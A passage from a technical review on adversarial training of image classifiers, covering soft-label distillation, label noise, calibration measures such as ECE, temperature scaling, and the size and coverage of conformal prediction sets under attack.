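A more direct test would give each training picture the target of another picture with the same true class and the same top-ranked class. This would preserve the teacher's mistakes, the typical rankings and the amount of variation within each class, but each ranking would come from a different picture. If the student became as robust as it does with the original targets, its robustness would not depend on rankings specific to each picture.

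Even if robustness fell in that test, the variation in rankings could be a by-product of robust features. Adversarial training might produce those features, and a student that learned to match the rankings could then recover some of the features.

### Where the rankings may come from

The ranking may reflect visible similarity, since Seguin and colleagues found look-alike neighbours for a few pictures. A change of eight levels per colour value can disrupt fine texture but hardly alters a frog's outline or overall colour, so adversarial training may favour features based on outline and colour.

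Another candidate is a mismatch between attacked pictures and their labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that an attack can make a picture more ambiguous, while adversarial training keeps the original label. If the correct probabilities for an attacked frog picture were 0.9 for frog and 0.1 for cat, the label "frog" would be wrong for about one in ten such pictures.

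They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of pictures grows, it is

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit and $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned class on clean pictures. $L$ limits how fast that probability can change as the picture changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature. For small perturbations, the bound rises with $\varepsilon$ and with the ambiguity of the clean pictures. If every clean picture were unambiguous, $q$ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero, so it would not constrain label errors.

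The theorem assumes that the attack uses an ideal classifier and that the probability curves upwards in every direction around each picture, which is a strong assumption for pictures with 3,072 colour values. A second theorem covers real networks but has more error terms.

Dong and colleagues also attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran standard training on the altered pictures. The new network clearly overfitted when the perturbations were large, such as 16/255, but not when they were random Gaussian noise, even at 80/255. This fits their account, but attacks may also add patterns specific to the attacked network, which random noise would not. At the usual limit of 8/255, most attacked pictures remain recognisable to people, so the labels may be less wrong than the theory implies.

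The mismatch could lead to varied rankings even though every training label names a single class. Suppose a network's features barely distinguish ten attacked pictures, eight of frogs and two of cats. The average cross-entropy for the ten is lowest when the network gives frog a probability of 0.8 and cat 0.2. Another group might mix frogs with birds. If attacks make more pictures from different classes look alike to the network, the second-ranked class for each frog picture would depend on which other class it is confused with. Dong and colleagues did not test this effect on rankings.

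### Soft labels for individual pictures

If the labels are the problem, better labels should help. Dong and colleagues trained a network adversarially, mixed its predictions for attacked pictures with the original labels, and used the result as labels for a second network. They chose the temperature and mixing ratio that gave the lowest loss on attacked validation pictures. On CIFAR-10, this raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 49.1% and the final accuracy from 41.4% to 48.8%.

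Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), the method of Wu and colleagues, does not need a network trained in advance. Its teacher is a running average of the student's own weights. After each update, the new average is 99.5% of the old one plus 0.5% of the student's current weights. For each picture, ADR makes a soft label as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's prediction $P_t$ for the clean picture at a raised temperature. On CIFAR-10 the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training.
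2. Set the teacher's share of the label, $\lambda$, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the teacher improves.
3. If the teacher ranks a wrong class first, reduce its share by the difference between that class's probability and the true class's. This gives the picture's own share, $\lambda_i$, which cannot go below zero.
4. Mix the prediction with the original label $y_i$:

$$P = \lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)y_i$$

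For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the teacher gives a frog picture cat 0.5, frog 0.4 and bird 0.1. The teacher's share falls to 0.8, and the soft label becomes frog 0.52, cat 0.40 and bird 0.08. The true class now comes first, but the label still shows that this frog looks more like a cat than a bird. ADR uses the soft label both to attack the picture and to train on the result.

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 networks at their best epoch and at the end of training. TinyImageNet-200 is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

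| Dataset | Original labels, best / final | ADR, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% / 43.2% | 50.4% / 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% / 19.7% | 26.9% / 24.2% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 18.1% / 15.9% | 19.5% / 18.8% |

ADR's gains at the best epoch are modest and overlap with those from other techniques. Testing the averaged weights instead of the latest ones raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 49.9% without soft labels, and adding ADR raised it to 50.9%. When the researchers also perturbed the weights during training, ADR raised accuracy only from 50.7% to 51.2%.

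### Uniform label smoothing

ADR's labels both reduce the target confidence and rank the alternatives. Label smoothing only reduces the confidence. With $N$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the new label is

$$y_{\mathrm{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the label for every frog picture is 0.91 for frog and 0.01 for each other class. The other nine classes are tied, so the label contains no information about which of them a particular frog most resembles.

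As the temperature goes to infinity, the teacher's prediction becomes uniform and ADR becomes label smoothing. Wu and colleagues included this case when they compared settings. They attribute ADR's robustness to a suitable finite temperature, which preserves the relations between classes.

In MNIST tests by Shafahi and colleagues, label smoothing did not help alone but did help when they also added Gaussian noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with noise and either smoothing or a penalty on large logits reached about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. But these tests predate AutoAttack, and Seguin and colleagues cite later studies in which label smoothing hid useful gradients from attacks and protected networks against only a few of them.

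The corrected targets ranked the true class first and the other classes in random order, so they came close to label smoothing. A student trained on them had almost no robustness.

### Teachers that are uncertain about hard pictures

Distillation can also use attacked images. Goldblum and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 student to match, on attacked images, the outputs its ResNet-18 teacher gave on clean ones. The student reached 50.2% adversarial accuracy, higher than the teacher's. Researchers have since examined why some robust teachers still produce poor students with this kind of training.

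*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces the problem to training pictures that a given design cannot learn to classify robustly. The researchers trained 60 networks of each design, using six methods and ten seeds, and identified the pictures that all 60 misclassified at their best epochs. Of the 50,000 training pictures, there were 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger WideResNet. In the paper's theoretical model, the student memorises noise if its teacher is confident about these pictures, but not if the teacher is uncertain.

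In one comparison across five distillation methods, the students of a teacher with an average entropy of 0.059 nats on the hard pictures averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training. The students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.882 nats averaged 50.6%. Across a larger set of public networks, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students, whereas higher teacher entropy on the hard pictures was associated with more robust students.

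These results concern per-image spread and do not show whether it matters which classes an uncertain teacher ranks second and third. The corrected targets of Seguin and colleagues kept the teacher's confidence for every picture but still produced a student with almost no robustness, which suggests that uncertainty alone is not always enough. But that student trained only on clean pictures, so it may have needed more information from its targets.

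### Comparison with human labels

Comparing a ranking with human judgments can test whether it reflects what a picture looks like. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments of the CIFAR-10 test set, about 51 per picture. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each class for each picture. For some pictures, people and the best standard network agreed on the top class but differed systematically over the others.

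The researchers also compared human labels specific to each picture with a single average human label for each class. Both kinds contain information about which classes are similar, but only the first varies within a class. The researchers fine-tuned standard networks on each kind and measured cross-entropy, where lower is better. For a DenseNet, a convolutional network, the cross-entropy against human labels for held-out pictures was 0.59 after fine-tuning on ordinary labels, 0.39 with class averages and 0.32 with picture-specific labels. The information about individual pictures therefore helped the network predict human judgments of new ones.

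The benefit of picture-specific labels was less clear on a separate set of new test pictures with ordinary labels. DenseNet's loss fell from 0.51 to 0.42 with class averages and to 0.40 with picture-specific labels, so class averages provided most of the improvement. For another network, PyramidNet, class averages did better than picture-specific labels, with a loss of 0.32 against 0.35.

Peterson and colleagues also reported that training on human labels made networks more resistant to attack, but their work, too, predates AutoAttack.

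*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) used CIFAR-10H to study which pictures networks get wrong. It scored each picture's label uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the assigned class, plus the share who chose the most popular other class. A picture labeled frog that 80% of people called a frog and 15% called a cat would score 0.35. The pictures that leading networks misclassified, including adversarially trained networks, had much higher scores than randomly chosen pictures. Some of the networks' mistakes therefore reflect real ambiguity in the pictures, but the study did not compare how networks and people rank the less likely classes.

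No published study appears to have tested whether adversarial training brings those lower ranks closer to human choices. CIFAR-10H could support such a test for second place on ambiguous pictures, but it has too few votes per picture to rank all ten classes. A class that 2% of people would choose has a 36% chance of getting no votes from 51 people.

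## What the variation implies for calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives its top class a probability of 0.8 on 100 pictures, about 80 of those predictions should be correct. Adversarial training lowers confidence, which can improve calibration or harm it, depending on whether confidence was too high or too low for the network's accuracy. More varied class rankings have no such direct effect, because the usual measure of calibration uses only the top class.

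### Expected calibration error

That measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence, find the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. An invented set of 100 predictions gives an ECE of 0.06:

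| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The network is overconfident in the first two groups, where confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfident in the third. Over all 100 predictions, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.76, so most of the error cancels out. ECE ignores the sign of each difference, which prevents this cancellation but also means that ECE does not show whether a network is mainly overconfident or underconfident.

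Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, define the two terms differently. Their overconfidence, $o$, is the mean confidence of the wrong predictions. Their underconfidence, $u$, is the mean of 1 minus the confidence of the correct predictions. For a network with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{mean confidence} - a = (1-a)\,o - a\,u$$

and the ECE is at least as large as this difference, whatever its sign.

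By these definitions, a network can become less overconfident and worse calibrated at the same time. Suppose a standard network is 95% accurate, with a mean confidence of 0.99 when right and 0.80 when wrong. Its overall mean confidence is 0.98, which is 0.03 above its accuracy. Suppose an adversarially trained network is 85% accurate, with a mean confidence of 0.70 when right and 0.45 when wrong. Its overconfidence is much lower, 0.45 against 0.80. But its overall mean confidence is 0.66, which is 0.19 below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 0.19.

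### Calibration below the top class

For each picture, ECE uses only the top class's probability and whether that class is correct, so reordering the other classes doesn't change it. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example differ only in the classes they rank below cat, so they have the same ECE.

Class-wise calibration error takes the lower ranks into account. For each class $c$, it groups all the pictures by the probability they received for that class, whether it ranked first or last. It then compares the mean probability in each group, $\bar p_{m,c}$, with the share of pictures that really belong to the class, $f_{m,c}$, and averages over the $K$ classes:

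$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{m,c}}{N}\,\left|f_{m,c}-\bar p_{m,c}\right|$$

Ordinary labels are enough for this, because a large group of pictures with a cat probability of 0.1 should contain about 10% cats.

Suppose four classifiers, with the classes cat, dog, frog and truck, all give cat a probability of 0.7 on the same 100 pictures. The first 50 pictures show 35 cats and 15 dogs, and the other 50 show 35 cats and 15 frogs. All four classifiers are right 70% of the time and have an ECE of zero. They differ in what they do with the remaining 0.3:

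| Where the remaining 0.3 goes | Predictions vary among the cats | ECE | Class-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to dog | No | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.15 to dog and 0.15 to frog | No | 0 | 0 |
| To dog in the first half, to frog in the second | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| To frog in the first half, to dog in the second | Yes | 0 | 0.15 |

Within-class variation therefore neither proves nor rules out good calibration, even when the measure covers every class. Variation adds information when it follows the alternatives that are actually likely for each picture, but calibration error does not reflect that information. The classifier that always splits the 0.3 evenly and the one that correctly changes its alternative both have a class-wise error of zero, but the first has an average cross-entropy of 0.82 and the second 0.61.

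Seguin and colleagues found agreement between adversarially trained networks. This isn't evidence of calibration either, because two networks could agree while both behaving like the last classifier in the table.

### Robust networks and their standard counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet) with standard networks of the same architectures. The robust networks were less confident in their wrong predictions on both clean and attacked images. The same was true for CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as blur, fog and noise.

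They also reported the mean expected calibration error (ECE) for CIFAR-10. Square Attack, in the last row, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients.

| Pictures | Standard networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Attacked with Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.67 for clean pictures cannot be an ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) if the standard networks were overconfident. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every group of predictions, the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE is at most 1 minus the accuracy. The 49 standard networks had clean accuracies between 76% and 96%, with an average of about 92%, which would limit their mean ECE to about 0.08.

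The mean ECE reported under PGD is also odd because it hardly changes, although an attack that brings accuracy close to zero while confidence stays high should raise ECE steeply.

The formula in the paper may explain this. It raises each difference to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary ECE, but as $p$ grows it approaches the largest difference in any group, which could well be 0.67 in a small group of mostly wrong predictions. The paper does not give the value of $p$, so this explanation is only a guess. The robust networks' 0.19 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Their clean accuracy averaged about 87%, so an ordinary ECE of 0.19 would mean that many of them were underconfident.

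The result for overconfidence does not depend on this formula, but the sizes of the ECE values should carry little weight. On CIFAR-100, the mean clean ECE was almost the same for standard networks (0.31) and robust ones (0.30). Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images.

Differences in training data complicate the comparison further. The researchers trained the standard CIFAR networks without extra data, even when the robust counterparts had used some. In ten of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust network was more accurate on clean images, the reverse of adversarial training's usual effect. Architecture matters too. Two robust networks with unusual designs, one with normalised features and the other an ensemble of three networks, were underconfident in their correct predictions,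 as were their standard counterparts.

#### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Confidence can be useful for spotting mistakes even when it is badly calibrated. One measure of how well it separates correct predictions from wrong ones is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Conversely, a network that gives every picture a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

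On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a standard 18-layer network had an AUC of 0.90, and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 0.85. Under PGD, the standard network's AUC fell to 0.09, meaning it nearly always assigned higher confidence to its wrong predictions than to its correct ones, while the adversarially trained network's AUC rose to 0.96. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 networks, the curves for the two kinds of training were similar on clean pictures but differed greatly under PGD. Adversarial training therefore makes confidence better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones mostly on attacked pictures.

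### A broader set of ImageNet networks

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, reported a less favourable result. It is separate from the 2020 paper on shared mistakes with the same short title. It measures nine properties of 326 ImageNet networks, including calibration, but compares only 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained networks. The average calibration error was 0.0056 for the standard networks and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones. The difference was significant only at a loose threshold of *p* < 0.2, not the usual 0.05.

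These values are so small because they combine two measures. Hesse and colleagues took the square root of the product of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive calibration error usually uses groups of equal size and averages over classes as well as groups. For any one picture, the differences between predicted and true probabilities add up to at most 2, so their average over 1,000 classes is at most 0.002. Unlike ECE alone, the combined measure also depends on the probabilities of classes ranked below the top one.

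To find out why their result differed from that of Grabinski and colleagues, they repeated the comparison with three pairs of ResNet-type networks similar to those in the earlier ImageNet test. The standard networks had a mean ECE of 0.27 and the robust ones had a mean of 0.09, so adversarial training again appeared to improve calibration. They attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's narrow choice of networks and concluded that adversarial training impairs calibration across a broader set.

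Their values for individual networks give a more mixed picture:

| Standard network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 0.0089 | 0.0069 and 0.0075 |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 0.0030 | 0.0083 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 0.0034 | 0.0072 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 0.0043 | 0.0081 |

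ConvNeXt-B has two values because the study included two adversarially trained versions and counted each as a pair. The error changed by less than 0.001 in each of the remaining four pairs, all ConvNeXt networks of other sizes. Over the eight convolutional pairs, the mean error is 0.0064 with either kind of training. The whole rise in the average comes from the three transformers, which are too few to support a general claim that adversarial training harms calibration.

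The disagreement comes from the choice of measure as well as the choice of networks. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 were both in the repeated comparison, where robust networks had the lower mean ECE, yet the combined measure is higher for both after adversarial training. The repeated comparison also has a milder form of the original's oddity. The reported mean ECE for the three standard networks is 0.27, but their accuracies of 70%, 76% and 78% would limit it to about 0.25 if they were overconfident.

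Across all 326 networks, the rank correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, so the correlation mainly reflects other differences between them.

### Work on underconfidence

Research on calibration has concentrated on overconfidence, but an adversarially trained network can easily be underconfident on clean images, because it learns a level of confidence that suits attacked images, which are harder to classify.

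Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, argue that adversarial training corrects overconfident mistakes and neglects correct predictions with too little confidence. They search for perturbations that keep the prediction correct but make it as uncertain as possible. The attack minimises the cross-entropy with the true label plus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. If the attack could reach any output, the true class would end up with a probability of

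$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, one class gets a probability of 0.25 and each of the other nine gets 0.083. In one ImageNet example, a ResNet-50 recognised a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. After the image was perturbed, the model still ranked Samoyed first, but with only 2.3% confidence.

Cheng and colleagues propose training on these pictures together with ordinary adversarial ones. Their paper is an unfinished draft whose main comparison tables are empty, so it offers little evidence that the method works.

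Evidential Adversarial Training, a method by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, instead of a single probability for each class. The distribution is narrower when the network has more evidence for its probabilities. One part of the loss promotes accuracy and reliable uncertainty on clean pictures, and the other makes the distributions for clean and attacked pictures match. Sournac and colleagues report a better trade-off between robustness and reliable uncertainty than earlier adversarial training methods.

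### Temperature scaling as a repair

Temperature scaling can often correct confidence without retraining. Researchers set aside some labelled pictures, compute the network's logits for them, and choose the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. They then divide every new picture's logits by that temperature. The temperature needs to be above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.

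The earlier two-class network uses the same logit gap for every picture. After adversarial training, its confidence of 0.70 matches its accuracy under attack. If its clean accuracy is 95%, it is underconfident by 0.25 on clean pictures. A temperature of 0.29 widens the gap from 0.85 to 2.94 and raises the confidence to 0.95, which matches the clean accuracy but makes the network overconfident by 0.25 on attacked pictures. The earlier example with normal distributions has the same conflict. A report of good calibration after temperature scaling therefore needs to state whether the researchers fitted the temperature on clean or attacked pictures.

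A single temperature also cannot correct overconfidence in some groups and underconfidence in others. In the table of 100 predictions, a higher temperature would reduce the network's overconfidence in the first two groups but worsen its underconfidence in the third.

Changing the temperature does not change how a network ranks the classes, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the example with four classifiers, the one that put frog second for the half with dogs would do so at any temperature. Calibrating an adversarially trained network also would not make its rankings vary less. Calibration can still help measure the variation, because fitting a temperature to each network before computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence would reduce the part of the difference between standard and adversarially trained networks that comes from confidence alone.

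### Miscalibration that imitates robustness

An extreme temperature can make a network look robust when it is not. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. One classifier was DeBERTa, a standard language network trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers changed only its temperature, then ran attacks that alter words or letters in the review.

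| Version of the network | Mean confidence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler (words) | Accuracy under DeepWordBug (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Very low temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 65.6% |
| Very high temperature | 50.0% | 89.0% | 21.0% | 32.2% |

All three versions give the same label to any given text, so every altered review that fools one of them fools the others. The attacks failed more often because they got less information from the network's confidence. An attack of this kind tries changes to the text and builds on those that lower the confidence. Suppose a change reduces the logit gap from 3 to 2. At a temperature of 1, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so the attacker can see that the change helped. At a temperature of 0.05, the gaps become 60 and 40, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both confidences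 to exactly 1, so the attacker sees no difference.

Raina and colleagues found that one adversarial training method unintentionally produced networks with almost 100% confidence but only 56.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. They traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to standard training, without any adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%.

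An attacker can undo the effect by applying a different temperature to the logits before searching for an adversarial example. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the researchers did this, and they recommend using temperature scaling in every robustness test. They also found that a higher temperature during training could bring a real improvement in robustness.

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually have smaller logit gaps, like the high-temperature version in the table, where the illusion was weaker. AutoAttack also guards against the illusion, because one of its attacks maximises a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all the logits are divided by the same number. Seguin and colleagues included this attack in their tests, so a change of temperature alone could not have produced the 41.5% adversarial accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network.

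## What the variation implies for reading a set of predicted classes

Some applications show a person several candidate classes for a picture, such as frog, cat and deer, and let the person choose. If adversarial training makes the alternatives to frog vary more from one frog picture to the next, these lists should vary more too. How noticeable this is depends on how many classes each list contains.

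### Top-k lists and prediction sets

The simplest list is the top *k*, the *k* classes that the network ranks highest. The list has the same length for every picture, whether the network gives frog a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. How often it contains the true class depends on the network, and nobody chooses that rate in advance.

A prediction set can have a different size for each picture. Conformal prediction methods build these sets so that they contain the true class at a chosen rate, often 90%, called the coverage. As Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, high coverage means little on its own because a set of all the classes always contains the true one. Researchers therefore also report the average set size and prefer smaller sets at the same coverage.

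### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. It needs a calibration set of labelled pictures that the network did not train on.

1. Choose a score that is high when a class fits a picture badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the class.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each of the *n* calibration pictures.
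3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new picture, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration pictures, and the network gives their true classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. Each picture's score is 1 minus that probability. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so each new set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25.

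The method works because the new picture is one of ten pictures of the same kind. Before anyone looks at the scores, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, which puts the true class in the set. This chance is the same even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor network produces larger sets.

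### Limits of the coverage guarantee

The 80% coverage is an average over pictures and possible calibration sets. With only nine calibration pictures, the threshold from any one set could give much higher or lower coverage.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) explains that coverage can also differ between groups of pictures. With ten equally common classes, nine could have 95% coverage and the tenth only 45%, and the average would still be 90%. This matters after adversarial training, which tends to widen the differences in accuracy between classes. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves the problem, but it leaves fewer calibration pictures for each threshold and usually makes the sets larger.

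Small sets and large sets can have different coverage too. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, grouped sets by size and found the group whose coverage was furthest from the 90% target. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, that group's coverage differed from the target by 2 to 11 percentage points across seven networks trained to resist attacks. A reader therefore cannot assume that a set of two classes has a 90% chance of containing the right one.

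The guarantee also requires the calibration pictures and the new pictures to be of the same kind. When Ghosh and colleagues attacked the test pictures but not the calibration pictures, coverage fell below 80% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, against a target of 90%. Some methods raise the threshold to allow for the worst permitted perturbation. But Yan, Romano and Weng found in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that a version of this approach with a valid proof often returned every class, until they changed the scores and the training to make the sets smaller.

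Another approach is to attack the calibration pictures as well, which restores the guarantee if the attacks match those on the test pictures. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested what happens when the two attacks differ in strength. They calibrated one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its coverage was 93.6% when the limit for test pictures was 2/255, 90.7% at 8/255 and 86.1% at 14/255. The average set size stayed between 4.3 and 4.4, so a reader could not tell from it that coverage was falling.

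### Set size and set contents

The procedure doesn't constrain which wrong classes enter a set. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example both give cat 0.7 for every cat picture. With the threshold of 0.25, A always outputs cat and dog, while B outputs cat and dog for the first picture, cat and frog for the second, and cat and truck for the third. Both have an average set size of 2 and include the true class every time, so neither measure distinguishes them.

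The same would be true of any score that depends only on a class's probability and the probabilities ranked above it. Swapping the probabilities of two wrong classes changes which of them enters the set, but not the size of the set.

It is harder to establish what an extra class means. If the set for a frog picture also contains "cat", the frog may look somewhat like a cat. One could test this with human votes like those Peterson and colleagues collected. If the frog does look like a cat, people should choose "cat" more often for that picture than for other frog pictures.

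Alternatively, the network may often confuse frogs with cats. Cat would then appear in most frog sets, as dog does in all of A's cat sets, and its presence would provide little information about the particular picture.

The extra class may also result from low confidence alone. If a network gives frog 0.30, cat 0.26, deer 0.25 and bird 0.19, a threshold of 0.25 includes frog, cat and deer but not bird. A slight change in the picture could replace deer with bird, so the presence of deer in the set does not show that the frog looks like a deer.

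Cresswell notes that people do better on classification tasks when they get smaller sets, and that a set is harder to explain when its classes seem incompatible. A set of frog and truck is probably harder to make sense of than one of frog and cat, even though both have two classes.

### Set sizes after adversarial training

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured how adversarial training affects set size. They used a ResNet-50, a target coverage of 90% and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (photographs of objects in 257 classes) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of bird). In the tests under attack, they attacked the calibration and test pictures in the same way.

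The main score for a class is the total probability of all the classes ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. Suppose a network gives frog 0.6, cat 0.3 and bird 0.1, and the random fraction is one half. The scores are 0.30 for frog, 0.75 for cat and 0.95 for bird, so a threshold of 0.8 gives a set containing frog and cat.

With standard training, the sets for clean pictures contained an average of 1.03 classes on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Under a 100-step PGD attack, they contained nearly every class. The attack makes the true class's probability so low that a threshold loose enough to include it for 90% of pictures also includes almost every other class.

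Adversarial training kept the sets much smaller under attack. The researchers also tested TRADES and MART. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified pictures. The table shows average set sizes.

| Pictures | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Adversarial | 1.62 | 6.19 | 13.89 | 8.45 |
| Clean | TRADES | 1.72 | 8.17 | 17.39 | 14.22 |
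| AutoAttack | Adversarial | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| AutoAttack | TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| AutoAttack | MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |
| 100-step PGD | Adversarial | 3.10 | 23.79 | 43.20 | 37.37 |
| 100-step PGD | TRADES | 3.31 | 27.60 | 44.80 | 52.18 |

Liu and colleagues present the AutoAttack results as evidence that TRADES and MART often enlarge the sets. MART did so on all four datasets, but TRADES did so only on CUB-200. On clean images and under PGD, however, TRADES produced larger sets than ordinary adversarial training on every dataset.

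The sets are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. This is probably because AutoAttack is designed to change the top-ranked class, whereas PGD keeps lowering the true class's probability after that has happened. If the true class falls only to second place, a set of two classes is enough to include it.

Adversarial training produced larger sets than standard training on clean pictures, with 1.62 classes against 1.03 on CIFAR-10 and 6.19 against 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Cresswell cites this work as showing that adversarial training makes networks more uncertain even without an attack.

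Lower accuracy probably accounts for part of the increase in set size, since a network that more often ranks the true class second or third needs larger sets to include it. A uniform drop in confidence cannot explain the increase. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature to each network before computing the scores, so multiplying all of a network's logits by the same number would not have changed its sets.

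On clean images, the adversarially trained networks' sets reached 97.4% coverage on CIFAR-10 and 93.3% on CIFAR-100, so smaller sets could have met the 90% target. A rule against empty sets would push coverage above the target when a network is accurate.

### Training for smaller sets

Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not determine the size of the predicted sets. Suppose two networks each classify half of the attacked pictures correctly. If the first network ranks the true class second on the other half, sets of two classes always include it. If the second network ranks it tenth on those pictures, it needs sets of ten to reach the same coverage.

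They tried two changes to adversarial training. One adds 0.3 times the prediction's entropy to the loss, which rewards concentrated predictions. The other multiplies each picture's loss by a weight that depends on the rank of its true class. The weight is

$$1 + \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}\, z^{a-1}(1-z)^{b-1}$$

where $z$ is the number of classes ranked above the true class divided by the total number of classes, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second term is the density of a beta distribution, so the researchers call this Beta weighting.

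With 100 classes, $a = 1.1$ and $b = 5$, a correctly classified picture has a weight of 1. The weight is about 4.8 if the true class ranks second and about 1.4 if it ranks fifty-first. Training therefore gives the most weight to near misses and less weight to pictures that the network already classifies correctly or is unlikely ever to learn.

Under AutoAttack, both changes reduced the average set size on all four datasets:

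| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
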